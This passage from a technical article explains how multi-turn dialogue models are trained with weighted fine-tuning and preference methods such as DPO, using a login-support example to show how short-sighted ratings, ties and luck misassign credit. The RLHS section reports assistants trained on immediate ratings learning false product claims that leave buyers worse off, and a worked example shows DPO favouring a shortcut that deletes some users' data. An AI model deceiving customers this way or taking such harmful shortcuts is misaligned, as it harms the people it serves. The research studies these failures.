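The average success rate across the ten groups rose by 47% relative to its original value. The researchers also left one group out of training at a time and tested the model on it. In these tests, success at finding the best of several options by trial rose from 42% to 62%, while success at a code-breaking game barely improved. The model transferred better than Horst and colleagues' smaller model did after SFT on other models' winning games. PAPRIKA trained on the model's own episodes, but it also added a second stage, so the winning episodes alone may not explain the difference.

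### One weight for every turn

Refit multiplies every reply in a conversation by the same score, so it doesn't solve credit assignment. If an agent insults a customer and then solves the problem, the insult gets as much weight as the solution. *BOOST*, the method in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), learns how much weight to give each conversation, but it has the same problem. The paper lists as a limitation that a single weight can miss the useful parts of a partly good conversation.

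Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, measured how much is lost by weighting all conversations equally. Their model had up to five attempts at a problem, and after each wrong answer the user replied only that it was incorrect. A conversation's weight is proportional to $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is a score that is higher for earlier solutions, and a smaller $\beta$ favours high scores more sharply. At their setting of $\beta = 0.1$, a conversation that solves the problem at the first attempt has at least 22,000 times the weight of one that never solves it, so the weighting is close to filtering out unsolved conversations, while also favouring quick solutions.

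The weights improved average scores across six benchmarks. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same conversations scored 54.9% without weights and 60.5% with them, while an 8-billion-parameter model scored 50.0% without and 55.6% with. A reinforcement-learning method that generates new conversations throughout training scored 60.2% with the smaller model and 56.1% with the larger one, but required much more computation.

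However, Mu and colleagues applied the weight only to the last reply in each conversation. Every earlier reply was a wrong answer, and in a test on 500 mathematics problems, training on all the replies gave lower accuracy. This approach suits tasks where only the last reply can be right. In the login example, it would leave out the question, the reply that most needs credit.

### Lucky conversations

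In all 48 successful conversations that opened with the reset instructions, the customer had forgotten their password. The agents guessed the cause and happened to be right. Weighting conversations by outcome gives these lucky guesses the same weight as sound decisions.

Sharper weights do not fix this. Mu and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently flexible model, their weighted loss has the same best policy as a standard reinforcement-learning objective, the expected score minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the original policy. Their proof assumes that the model's reply fully determines the user's next message. Real customers are less predictable, so the two objectives have different best policies. With $\beta = 0.1$ in the login example, the best policy for the reinforcement-learning objective asks 83% of the time, because that objective depends on average success rates. The best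 policy for weighted SFT asks 27% of the time, because nearly all the weight goes to individual successes and most of those were lucky guesses.

Choosing the best of several attempts can increase the role of luck. Suppose a simulator replays each login customer 20 times with the same hidden cause, and developers keep the quickest success, as PAPRIKA does. For a forgotten password, the quickest success comes from sending the instructions at once. For a locked account, only opening with the question works. The selected conversations therefore open with the question about 40% of the time, and a model trained on them gets 72% of customers logged in. More rounds would not raise this figure, because a correct guess is always quicker than a question.

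### Strategies missing from the data

If none of the recorded agents asks the question, its weighted share is zero however the conversations are weighted. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the conversations they collected. Generating new conversations halfway through training improved results modestly.

A language model assigns some probability to almost any reply, so fresh conversations may eventually contain a strategy that the records lack. But if a model asks the login question once in 10,000 conversations, ten rounds of filtering raise that only to about once in 170, and the first rounds need tens of thousands of conversations to include the question at all. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that PAPRIKA has the same limitation, since the starting model must already produce good behaviour within a practical number of attempts.

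## What a preference between two replies leaves out

Weighted SFT needs a score for every conversation, whereas preference training needs only comparisons. A rater reads a conversation history and two candidate replies, then picks the better reply. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that these judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

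Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly raters would score a reply. They then use reinforcement learning to make the dialogue model's replies score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is meant to achieve the same result with a single loss and no separate reward model.

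### Deriving the DPO loss

At a history $s$, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(s,a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the score of reply $a$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the SFT model. The penalty stops the policy from drifting to replies that the reward model cannot score reliably, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

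The best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{a}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

It multiplies each reply's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the normalising term $Z(s)$ makes the results sum to 1. To see that this is the optimum, solve the formula for $r$ and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

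$$\beta\log Z(s) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Nobody can compute $Z(s)$ exactly for a language model, because the sum covers every reply the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by working with the score instead:

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + \beta\log Z(s).$$

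The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one reply to another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \succ a' \mid s) = \sigma\big(r(s,a) - r(s,a')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Both replies answer the same history, so $\beta\log Z(s)$ appears in both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. What remains contains only the policy and the reference model. Choosing the policy that makes the raters' recorded choices most probable gives the DPO loss, where $a^+$ is the preferred reply and $a^-$ the other:

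$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right)\right].$$

Training on a pair makes the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely. The change is larger when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. A normalizing term in the training objective cancels only because the two replies share a history, which is an obstacle when developers want to compare later turns of two conversations that have already diverged.

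### Training only the last reply

When a recorded conversation contains several replies, developers usually apply this loss only to the last one and treat everything before it as fixed history. Rafailov and colleagues did this with a set of multi-turn conversations from Anthropic.

In a login conversation that opens with the model's question, the last reply is the instructions the model sends after the customer answers. Training on that reply can teach the model to send unlocking instructions to a customer who reports a lock message. But the opening question is part of the history, and the loss has no term for its probability. The model can therefore learn to use the answer perfectly without becoming more likely to ask the question. Any change in how often it asks is a side effect of adjusting parameters that all its replies share.

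Developers can also create a pair at every turn, so that the loss has a separate term for the opening. But the histories still come from old conversations, so preference training has the same mismatch as SFT. For example, the recorded agents might have asked a yes-or-no question about a lock message, while the model asks "What seems to be the problem?" A customer may then reply with a paragraph about their new phone, and the model has not been trained to choose instructions after a reply like that.

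Gao and colleagues call this mismatch covariate shift. Sampling new replies from the current model does not remove it if the histories before those replies are still old. Their method, REFUEL, has the current model write the histories as well.

Preference training can create a mismatch that perfect imitation would avoid. A model that imitated the support agents perfectly would produce the same conversation histories they did. Preference training is meant to change the model's replies, so the better it works on early turns, the less the recorded histories resemble the ones that precede the model's later replies.

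### Raters who see only the next reply

Even with the right histories, the labels can leave out a reply's later effects. Suppose raters see the customer's complaint and the two possible openings, but nothing that happens afterwards, and 70% prefer the reset instructions because the question looks like a delay in helping.

With enough labels and a sufficiently flexible model, the DPO loss is lowest when the model's implied preferences match the raters'. If $q$ is the probability of asking before training and $q'$ the probability afterwards, then

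$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\times\left(\frac{0.3}{0.7}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The SFT model asks 20% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, DPO lowers this to about 10%, and the success rate falls from 66% to 63%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model asks about once in 19,000 conversations, and success falls to 60%. The table also shows what would happen if the raters were evenly split or preferred the question.

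| Raters who prefer the question | Asks, β = 1 | Success, β = 1 | Asks, β = 0.1 | Success, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 63% | 0.005% | 60% |
| 50% | 20% | 66% | 20% | 66% |
| 70% | 37% | 71% | 99.9% | 90% |

In every row, DPO shifts the model toward the replies that the raters preferred. With far-sighted raters, it would improve the opening more than one round of filtering does. A small $\beta$ amplifies the raters' preference whether or not it is right, so small values do the most damage when the raters are wrong.

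Taking a majority vote makes short-sighted labels worse. If developers collect several ratings for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, a 70% preference becomes 100%. The loss then keeps falling as the model asks fewer questions, whatever the value of $\beta$.

The 70% figure is invented, but in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that real raters have the same bias and may prefer a complete answer based on a guess to a clarifying question. They offer this as a likely reason why models seldom ask for clarification, but they did not measure how human raters choose.

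### Models that answer too soon

There is better evidence that models commit to answers too early. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions from existing tests, for tasks including programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries, and split each into pieces. A simulated user opened with the general request, then revealed at most one more piece per turn. Fifteen models attempted each task ten times in each format.

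Average scores fell by 39% when the user gave the instruction in pieces over several messages instead of all at once. When the user listed all the pieces in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The models' best attempts got only moderately worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled.

The scoring favoured the conversations, because a model could try an answer at every turn and got credit for its best one, as Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version of the paper. When they warned models that the user would give incomplete instructions over several turns, scores rose by only about 1%.

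Laban and colleagues compared conversations on the programming and arithmetic tasks by when the model first attempted a full answer. The average score was 30.9 out of 100 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. They suggest that early answers contain guesses about missing details, which conflict with what the user says later. Even correct programs were 27% longer after a conversation than after a single full instruction, which fits the idea that models build on their old attempts instead of starting again.

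The comparison of early and late answers may exaggerate the harm of answering early. A correct answer ends the conversation, so a successful first attempt will tend to come near the end of its conversation. The simulated user also keeps supplying information whether or not the model asks for it. In the login example, the customer would mention the lock message on their second turn without being asked. The experiment therefore tests the harm of guessing early more than the benefit of asking.

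Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's early 2026 article *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) covers conversations in which users change their request along the way, and reports drops of up to about 30% from single-turn accuracy. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) covers models that could retrieve documents. Most still did worse in conversation, but at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

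These studies compare finished models, so they don't show which part of training causes the problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) supports the view that the models don't lack ability. In that study, models of 3 to 14 billion parameters were trained to respond to a request given over several messages as the same model would if it received the full request in one. The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance without help from a stronger model. They evidently had most of the skills they needed, but this doesn't show whether preference training had kept them from using those skills.

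### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Training can encourage early answers even without raters. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If every training problem contains all the information needed to solve it, a reply that asks a question instead of answering always scores 0.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPO*, used RLVR to train two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, then tested them on problems whose conditions arrived over several turns. The training made the models more likely to answer directly when information was missing. Their multi-turn accuracy still rose, which Wang and colleagues attributed to better mathematics. A model's overall score can therefore improve even when it answers too early more often.

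An alternative, ICPO, removes one or two conditions from some of the training problems, which makes them unsolvable. On these problems, a reply earns 1 if it asks for clarification, discusses the problem, hedges or refuses, and 0 if it attempts an answer.

| Training | Multi-turn accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters | Multi-turn accuracy, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.0% | 35.4% |
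| Standard RLVR | 26.1% | 47.2% |
| ICPO | 32.8% | 55.4% |

The 75% average improvement that Wang and colleagues report matches the gain over the original models. ICPO improved accuracy over standard RLVR by 26% for the smaller model and 17% for the larger one. The two methods had almost the same average scores on ordinary mathematics tests.

ICPO's objective is still myopic, because each reward depends only on the current reply. A refusal earns as much as a well-chosen question, and training does not check whether the user's answer would help. The method can reward caution on the right problems because the developers removed the information themselves and know which problems are incomplete. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) also combines rewards for correct answers with rewards for abstaining, and reports better results than its baselines on every task.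 Both studies show that one-step rewards can encourage or discourage early answers, but neither tests the effect of human preference labels.

### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues changed the labels and kept the DPO loss. They used short factual questions, many of which have several reasonable interpretations. For each one, the model wrote six clarifying questions. Simulated users with different interpretations in mind replied to each clarifying question, and the model then gave each user a final answer. The label depended on how often those final answers were right, averaged over the users. When answering directly did equally well, Zhang and colleagues preferred the direct answer, so that the model would not learn to ask needlessly.

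Preference labels need to compare success rates averaged over users. In the login example, the question wins the comparison because its average success rate is higher. Suppose developers instead label each customer's conversation separately and still resolve ties in favor of the instructions. The question then wins only if the account is locked and the customer answers properly, which happens $0.4 \times 0.9 = 36\%$ of the time. DPO with $\beta = 1$ would lower the rate of asking from 20% to 12%, even though every label reflects the later turns.

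For comparison, Zhang and colleagues labelled the same candidates with an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies. The table gives F1 scores on the 1,960 test questions. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the expected answers it finds.

| Training | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Gemma (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on clarifying questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
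| DPO with single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| DPO with later-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Later-turn labels improved scores by 4 to 6 points over single-turn labels, which had clearly helped one model but barely helped the other two. The loss and the candidates were the same, so the labels caused the difference. Because every model in the table always asks a question, the result shows that single-turn labels are poor at identifying useful questions, but not that they stop models from asking.

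In a further experiment, the models could reply with either a question or an answer. The Llama 2 model replied with a question about 12% of the time before DPO and 56% of the time after DPO with later-turn labels, and its F1 score rose from 21.3 to 24.3. But a version that replied with questions equally often, at random, scored 23.4, so the training made questions more frequent without much improving their timing.

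The simulated users also had an advantage over real ones, because they knew the correct answer when they replied to the clarifying question. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but subtler hints could remain. Such hints may partly explain why asking improved results even on questions with only one interpretation.

### Feedback in hindsight

Some consequences appear only after the conversation ends. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a shopping assistant that can see the features of three products while the customer cannot. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution might be told that a model has it, buy that model and rate the chat highly before discovering that the claim was false.

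An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the assistant's words influence that expectation. Training on such ratings can therefore reward false promises. RLHS simulates the customer's decision and its outcome before asking for feedback. The assistant can still influence what the customer buys, but overstating a product's quality no longer gets a good rating if the product then disappoints. Liang and colleagues point out that this works even if the simulation is imperfect, provided its errors do not depend on what the assistant said.

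The researchers collected 11,000 preference pairs for each type of advice. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customer, predicted the outcomes and chose the better conversation in each pair. The researchers trained smaller Llama models on these labels with DPO and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method. With immediate feedback, simulated customers became more satisfied during training, but the true value of their purchases fell. With hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and true value rose.

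The researchers then ran a study with 200 people, using two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, each trained with DPO on one kind of label. Participants had a shopping requirement, chose which questions to ask the assistant, received replies that one of the two models had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant before and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

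Utility in the table is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. Regret is how often people regretted their decision, based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
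| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings were indistinguishable, although one assistant left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. This is stronger evidence about short-sighted feedback than the simulations, because real people gave the ratings and made the decisions. But it concerns misleading product claims, not whether an assistant asks enough questions.

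Ratings given in hindsight can also miss failures. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so they could not mark the assistant down for talking them out of a suitable product. A support customer who closes the chat after getting the wrong instructions would be in a similar position, unless someone told them that a single question would have solved the problem.

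## Why a preference between two whole conversations gives ambiguous credit

Developers can also collect preferences by having a person or a program compare two finished conversations that began with the same user message. The label reflects the late effects of early replies. But one label covers all the replies in both conversations, and training has to divide the credit among them.

### The DPO loss for complete conversations

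The most direct way to train on such a pair is to treat each conversation as one long reply. Its probability is the product of the model's probabilities for its replies and the user's probabilities for their messages. The user's probabilities are the same under the policy and the reference model, so they cancel in the ratio of the two. If $\tau^+$ is the preferred conversation, with $T^+$ turns, and $\tau^-$ is the other, with $T^-$ turns, what remains is a difference between two sums of log-ratios:

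$$m_\theta = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T^+}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)} - \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T^-}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m_\theta)\big].$$

Training lowers this loss by following its gradient:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T^+}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t^+\mid s_t^+) - \sum_{t=1}^{T^-}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\right)\right].$$

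The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)$ varies between pairs but is the same for every turn within a pair. It starts at $\beta/2$, when the policy equals the reference model and the margin $m_\theta$ is zero, and shrinks to about $0.05\beta$ when the margin reaches 3. Throughout training, the loss pushes up every reply in the preferred conversation with equal weight and pushes down every reply in the other. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) names this equal weighting as a limitation of the loss for long tasks. If both conversations open with the same reply, its two terms cancel, so it gets neither credit nor blame.

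### Pairs that end alike

Suppose a developer pairs login conversations that open with the question against ones that open with the reset instructions. Both succeed in $0.9 \times 0.6 = 54\%$ of pairs and both fail in 4%, so 58% of pairs have the same outcome. Only the conversation that opens with the question succeeds in 36% of pairs, and only the one that opens with the instructions in 6%. If raters prefer the successful conversation and choose at random when the outcomes match, they prefer the one that opens with the question in $36 + 29 = 65\%$ of pairs.

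When coin tosses break ties, an opening's share of the labels is 50% plus half the difference in success rates, so ties weaken the signal but don't reverse it. A 65% share exceeds the usual 95% margin for chance after about 43 pairs. But an opening that raises success by only two percentage points wins 51% of the labels, which takes about 9,600 pairs to detect.

Now suppose that agents who send the wrong instructions can recover by asking the question afterwards, so that both openings succeed 90% of the time. Then 82% of pairs are ties, the rest split evenly, and the labels contain no information about which opening is better. This is correct if only logging in matters, since the openings are then equally good. But the labels also omit the customer's wasted first attempt, which the company may care about.

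DPO cannot record a tie because its loss requires a winner for every pair. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses, and test the effect of keeping such pairs in translation and summarisation. For translation, they had a model write 32 versions of each sentence and used an automatic quality score to choose two pairs. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a near-tie. Adding the near-ties to the clear pairs made DPO's results worse on all the tasks and kept the trained model closer to the reference model.

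Chen and colleagues then replaced the Bradley–Terry model with two older models that assign ties their own probability. In one, a rater declares a winner only if the difference in quality exceeds a threshold. On a tied pair, training pulls the margin towards zero instead of widening it. With losses based on these models, the researchers could add near-ties without the drop in quality.

The table compares four ways of handling ties in the login example, with $\beta = 1$ and a model that initially asks 20% of the time. We assume that training changes only the opening. For the tie-aware loss, we set the threshold so that equally good conversations tie half the time.

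| Treatment of tied pairs | Labels for the question | Model asks | Customers logged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 86% | 60% | 78% |
| Toss a coin | 65% | 32% | 70% |
| Use a tie-aware loss | 36%, with 58% ties | 34% | 70% |
| Prefer the shorter conversation | 36% | 12% | 64% |

The last row matches the earlier example in which developers settled every tie in favour of the instructions. Raters can have the same effect if they choose between equally successful conversations by length or tone. In this example, the question becomes less common if raters favour the direct answer in more than about three-quarters of ties. Collecting more labels from the same raters would only reinforce the error.

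### Dividing one score among several turns

Suppose an agent asks the login question, sends unlocking instructions and then confirms that they worked. The conversation scores 1. A reward model that scores each turn could reach that total in many ways, including these three.

| Division of the score | Question | Instructions | Confirmation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
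| Equal shares | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The Bradley–Terry model compares only totals, so all three divisions lead to the same predicted preference between this conversation and any other. But in one division the instructions did nothing, in another they helped, and in the third they did harm.

This ambiguity is less serious than it looks. If two divisions give the same total to every possible conversation, then every policy has the same expected return under both, and the same policy is best. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use a more general form of this fact. Two reward functions have the same best policy if some function $\Phi$ of the history links them:

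$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

When these rewards are summed over a conversation, each intermediate $\Phi$ is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO selects the member of this family in which each step's reward is its advantage under the best policy. They prove this for single tokens, where the next history is the old one plus the new token.

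The researchers also looked for this division of credit in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on preferences between whole summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The model's log-ratios were low on the two false details and roughly unchanged on the other words. So DPO can, at least sometimes, locate an error that the preference label doesn't identify. The evidence is a few examples that they inspected by eye, and summaries, unlike dialogues, contain no user turns.

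With limited data, how credit is divided among the turns does matter. One pair constrains only the margin, and a model can reach a margin of 0.9 by raising the log-ratio of the opening by 0.9 or those of three replies by 0.3 each. Both give the same loss, but the resulting models open conversations differently. Repeating the same conversations doesn't remove the ambiguity. If the agents who ask the question are also the only ones who offer a follow-up call, a reward model can credit either habit, and this affects how it scores a conversation with a call but no question. Training on conversations that contain only one of the two would resolve this.

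Cutting conversations into excerpts of equal length adds a further ambiguity. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that adding a constant to the reward for every step then raises the total reward of both excerpts equally, so no preference changes. But the best policy can change completely. If a task takes away 1 point per step until the goal, adding 2 points per step makes it best never to reach the goal. In a support chat, the same labels would fit either a small penalty or a small bonus for each extra turn.

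### Good replies in losing conversations

In 6% of the login pairs, the conversation with the question fails and the one with the instructions succeeds. The gradient then makes the question and every sensible reply after it less likely. *SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in role-played negotiations and other social tasks, where training on whole sessions treats the error-free turns of a losing session as bad output.

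*ForkGRPO* (2026) presents a method for models that write text by gradually filling in blanks, and it measures such errors. It estimates the value of a partly written response by completing it several times and averaging the final scores. In successful responses, about 1% to 5% of segments lowered the expected score, although a single score for the whole response would have rewarded them. The opposite error, penalising a useful segment in a failed response, was more common. The measurements cover single responses, so the percentages may not apply to conversations.

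In the login example, the errors average out. If a coin toss decides ties, 65 of every 100 pairs raise the question's probability and 35 lower it, so the net change is in the right direction. The updates are still noisy, and much of the noise comes from turns that hardly matter. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) analyses agents that act over many turns and finds that routine turns make the gradient more variable but add nothing to its expected direction. For example, the updates that change the probability of the decisive question also raise or lower the probability of a greeting at random.

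Apologies are a harder case because they occur mostly in conversations that have already gone wrong. Suppose half the agents who send the wrong instructions apologise and half do not, and both groups lose to agents who made no mistake. Training pushes down the probability of both replies, but the two pushes cancel because making one reply to a history less likely makes the others more likely. Pairs that compare an agent who apologised with one who did not can then show whether apologising helps. But if every agent who sends the wrong instructions apologises, nothing offsets the downward push, and probability shifts towards replies that nobody has tried.

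*RTPO* (2026) similarly notes that, in reinforcement learning, the score of a whole conversation combines a turn's own contribution with the effects of the history before it and chance events after it. Comparing scores isolates the turn's contribution only if the conversations share the same history up to that turn, which is the reason for comparing continuations from a shared prefix.

DPO can also make the replies in winning conversations less likely. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred responses first, so its own responses tend to resemble them. Rafailov and colleagues show that the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, averaged over the reference model's own responses, equals minus the KL divergence between the two models. This average therefore falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. The DPO loss still improves as long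 as the log-ratio falls further for the losing responses.

### Lucky and unlucky users

A conversation can also be preferred because the user happened to be easy to help. Ma and colleagues observe that when both sessions start from scratch, the better score may come from the other speaker's behaviour. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) derives how this affects the whole-conversation loss.

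The derivation starts from the policy that maximises expected return minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference model at each turn. Let $V^*$ and $Q^*$ be the value and Q-value under that policy, with the cost of future divergence included. The Q-value of a reply is what the model can expect once the user has responded:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

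After the last turn, $V^*$ is zero. At each turn, the best policy has the same form as in the single-reply case, with the Q-value in place of the immediate score:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms shows that the log-ratio of a reply, multiplied by $\beta$, is $Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)$. Adding these up over the conversation, and adding and subtracting $r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$ at each turn, gives

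$$\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t}_{\text{total reward}} - \underbrace{V^*(s_1)}_{\text{starting value}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\underbrace{\Big[Q^*(s_t,a_t) - \big(r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\big)\Big]}_{\text{expected minus realised value}}.$$

When two conversations begin with the same message, the starting value cancels but the bracketed terms remain. Each term measures how much worse the conversation went than could be expected after the model's reply, and it is zero only if the effect of the user's response on the value is predictable.

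For the login example with $\beta = 1$, the starting value is 0.67 if all agents handle the later turns the same way. The next table shows the sum of the terms for each kind of conversation.

| Conversation | Total reward minus starting value | Expected minus realised value | Sum of log-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, success | 0.33 | −0.10 | 0.23 |
| Question, failure | −0.67 | +0.90 | 0.23 |
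| Instructions, success | 0.33 | −0.40 | −0.07 |
| Instructions, failure | −0.67 | +0.60 | −0.07 |

A lucky conversation and an unlucky one have the same sum under the best policy, because the model made the same choices in both, but labels based on outcomes favor the lucky one. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with the final score as the hidden score, a successful guess beats a failed question 73% of the time, while the best policy's margin for that pair implies 43%. Whole-conversation DPO pushes the policy toward 73%, which is possible only by distorting the probabilities of the replies.

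In the login example, the distortion is small. With $\beta = 0.1$ and unlimited labels of this kind, DPO produces a model that asks 80% of the time, close to the best policy's 83%. The distortion can be much worse when a reply carries a small chance of disaster. Suppose a careful reply always scores 0, and a shortcut scores 1 for 90% of users but deletes the data of the other 10%, for a score of −20. The shortcut's average score is −1.1, but it still wins 66% of comparisons, because each disaster can lose only one comparison, however low its score. If the reference model chooses each reply half the time and $\beta = 1$, DPO makes the model take the shortcut 66% of the time, while the best policy would take it 25% of the time.

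The derivation goes wrong when it treats a conversation as one long reply. The best policy for single replies reweights them by their scores. Reweighting whole conversations the same way would require making favorable user responses more common as well as good replies, but the model controls only its own replies.

Xiong and colleagues studied mathematics problems in which the model writes code and a program returns the result. The same code always gives the same result, so the bracketed terms vanish and the loss is valid. They based the labels only on the final answer and trained the model over repeated rounds of new data. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.5% to 83.9% on a set of school problems and from 46.1% to 51.2% on a harder set. A model can therefore learn from one label shared among many turns when the environment is predictable.

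They state that the loss is biased for conversations with a person or another language model. They also show that, with probability at least 0.9, the total of the bracketed terms between turns is at most four times the square root of the summed variances. If each user message adds the same variance, this bound doubles when the number of messages quadruples. They suggest training a second network to estimate values and subtracting the luck from the margin. They did not test this correction, and they point out that it would remove much of the difference between DPO and ordinary reinforcement learning.

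### Outcomes or decisions

All of this assumes that raters prefer the conversation with the better outcome. They might instead prefer the one with the better decisions. Knox and colleagues call these two models partial return and regret, and illustrate the difference with a lottery ticket: a rater who looks at outcomes approves of a winning ticket, while a rater who looks at decisions objects to buying it. Under the regret model,

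$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = \sigma\left(\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t) - \sum_t A^*(s'_t,a'_t)\right),$$

where $A^*$ is a reply's advantage under the best policy. In the login example, the question has an advantage of 0 and the instructions have one of −0.3, whatever happens afterwards. A rater of this kind would favour a failed question over a lucky guess.

The quantity $Q^* - V^*$ in the derivation is an advantage that includes the divergence penalty. If raters judge conversations by the sum of these advantages, the margin in whole-conversation DPO matches their preferences exactly, even when users are unpredictable. Rafailov and colleagues note that an earlier method, contrastive preference learning, uses this assumption to extend direct preference training beyond deterministic settings.

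Knox and colleagues tested the regret and partial return models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared short stretches of a delivery van's route on a grid. The regret model predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. People considered where the van started and ended, not only the points it collected on the way. But the van always went where its driver steered it, so the experiment could not show whether people allow for luck. The two models also make the same predictions when complete routes share a starting point in such a predictable task. The result is therefore weak evidence about how people compare whole conversations.

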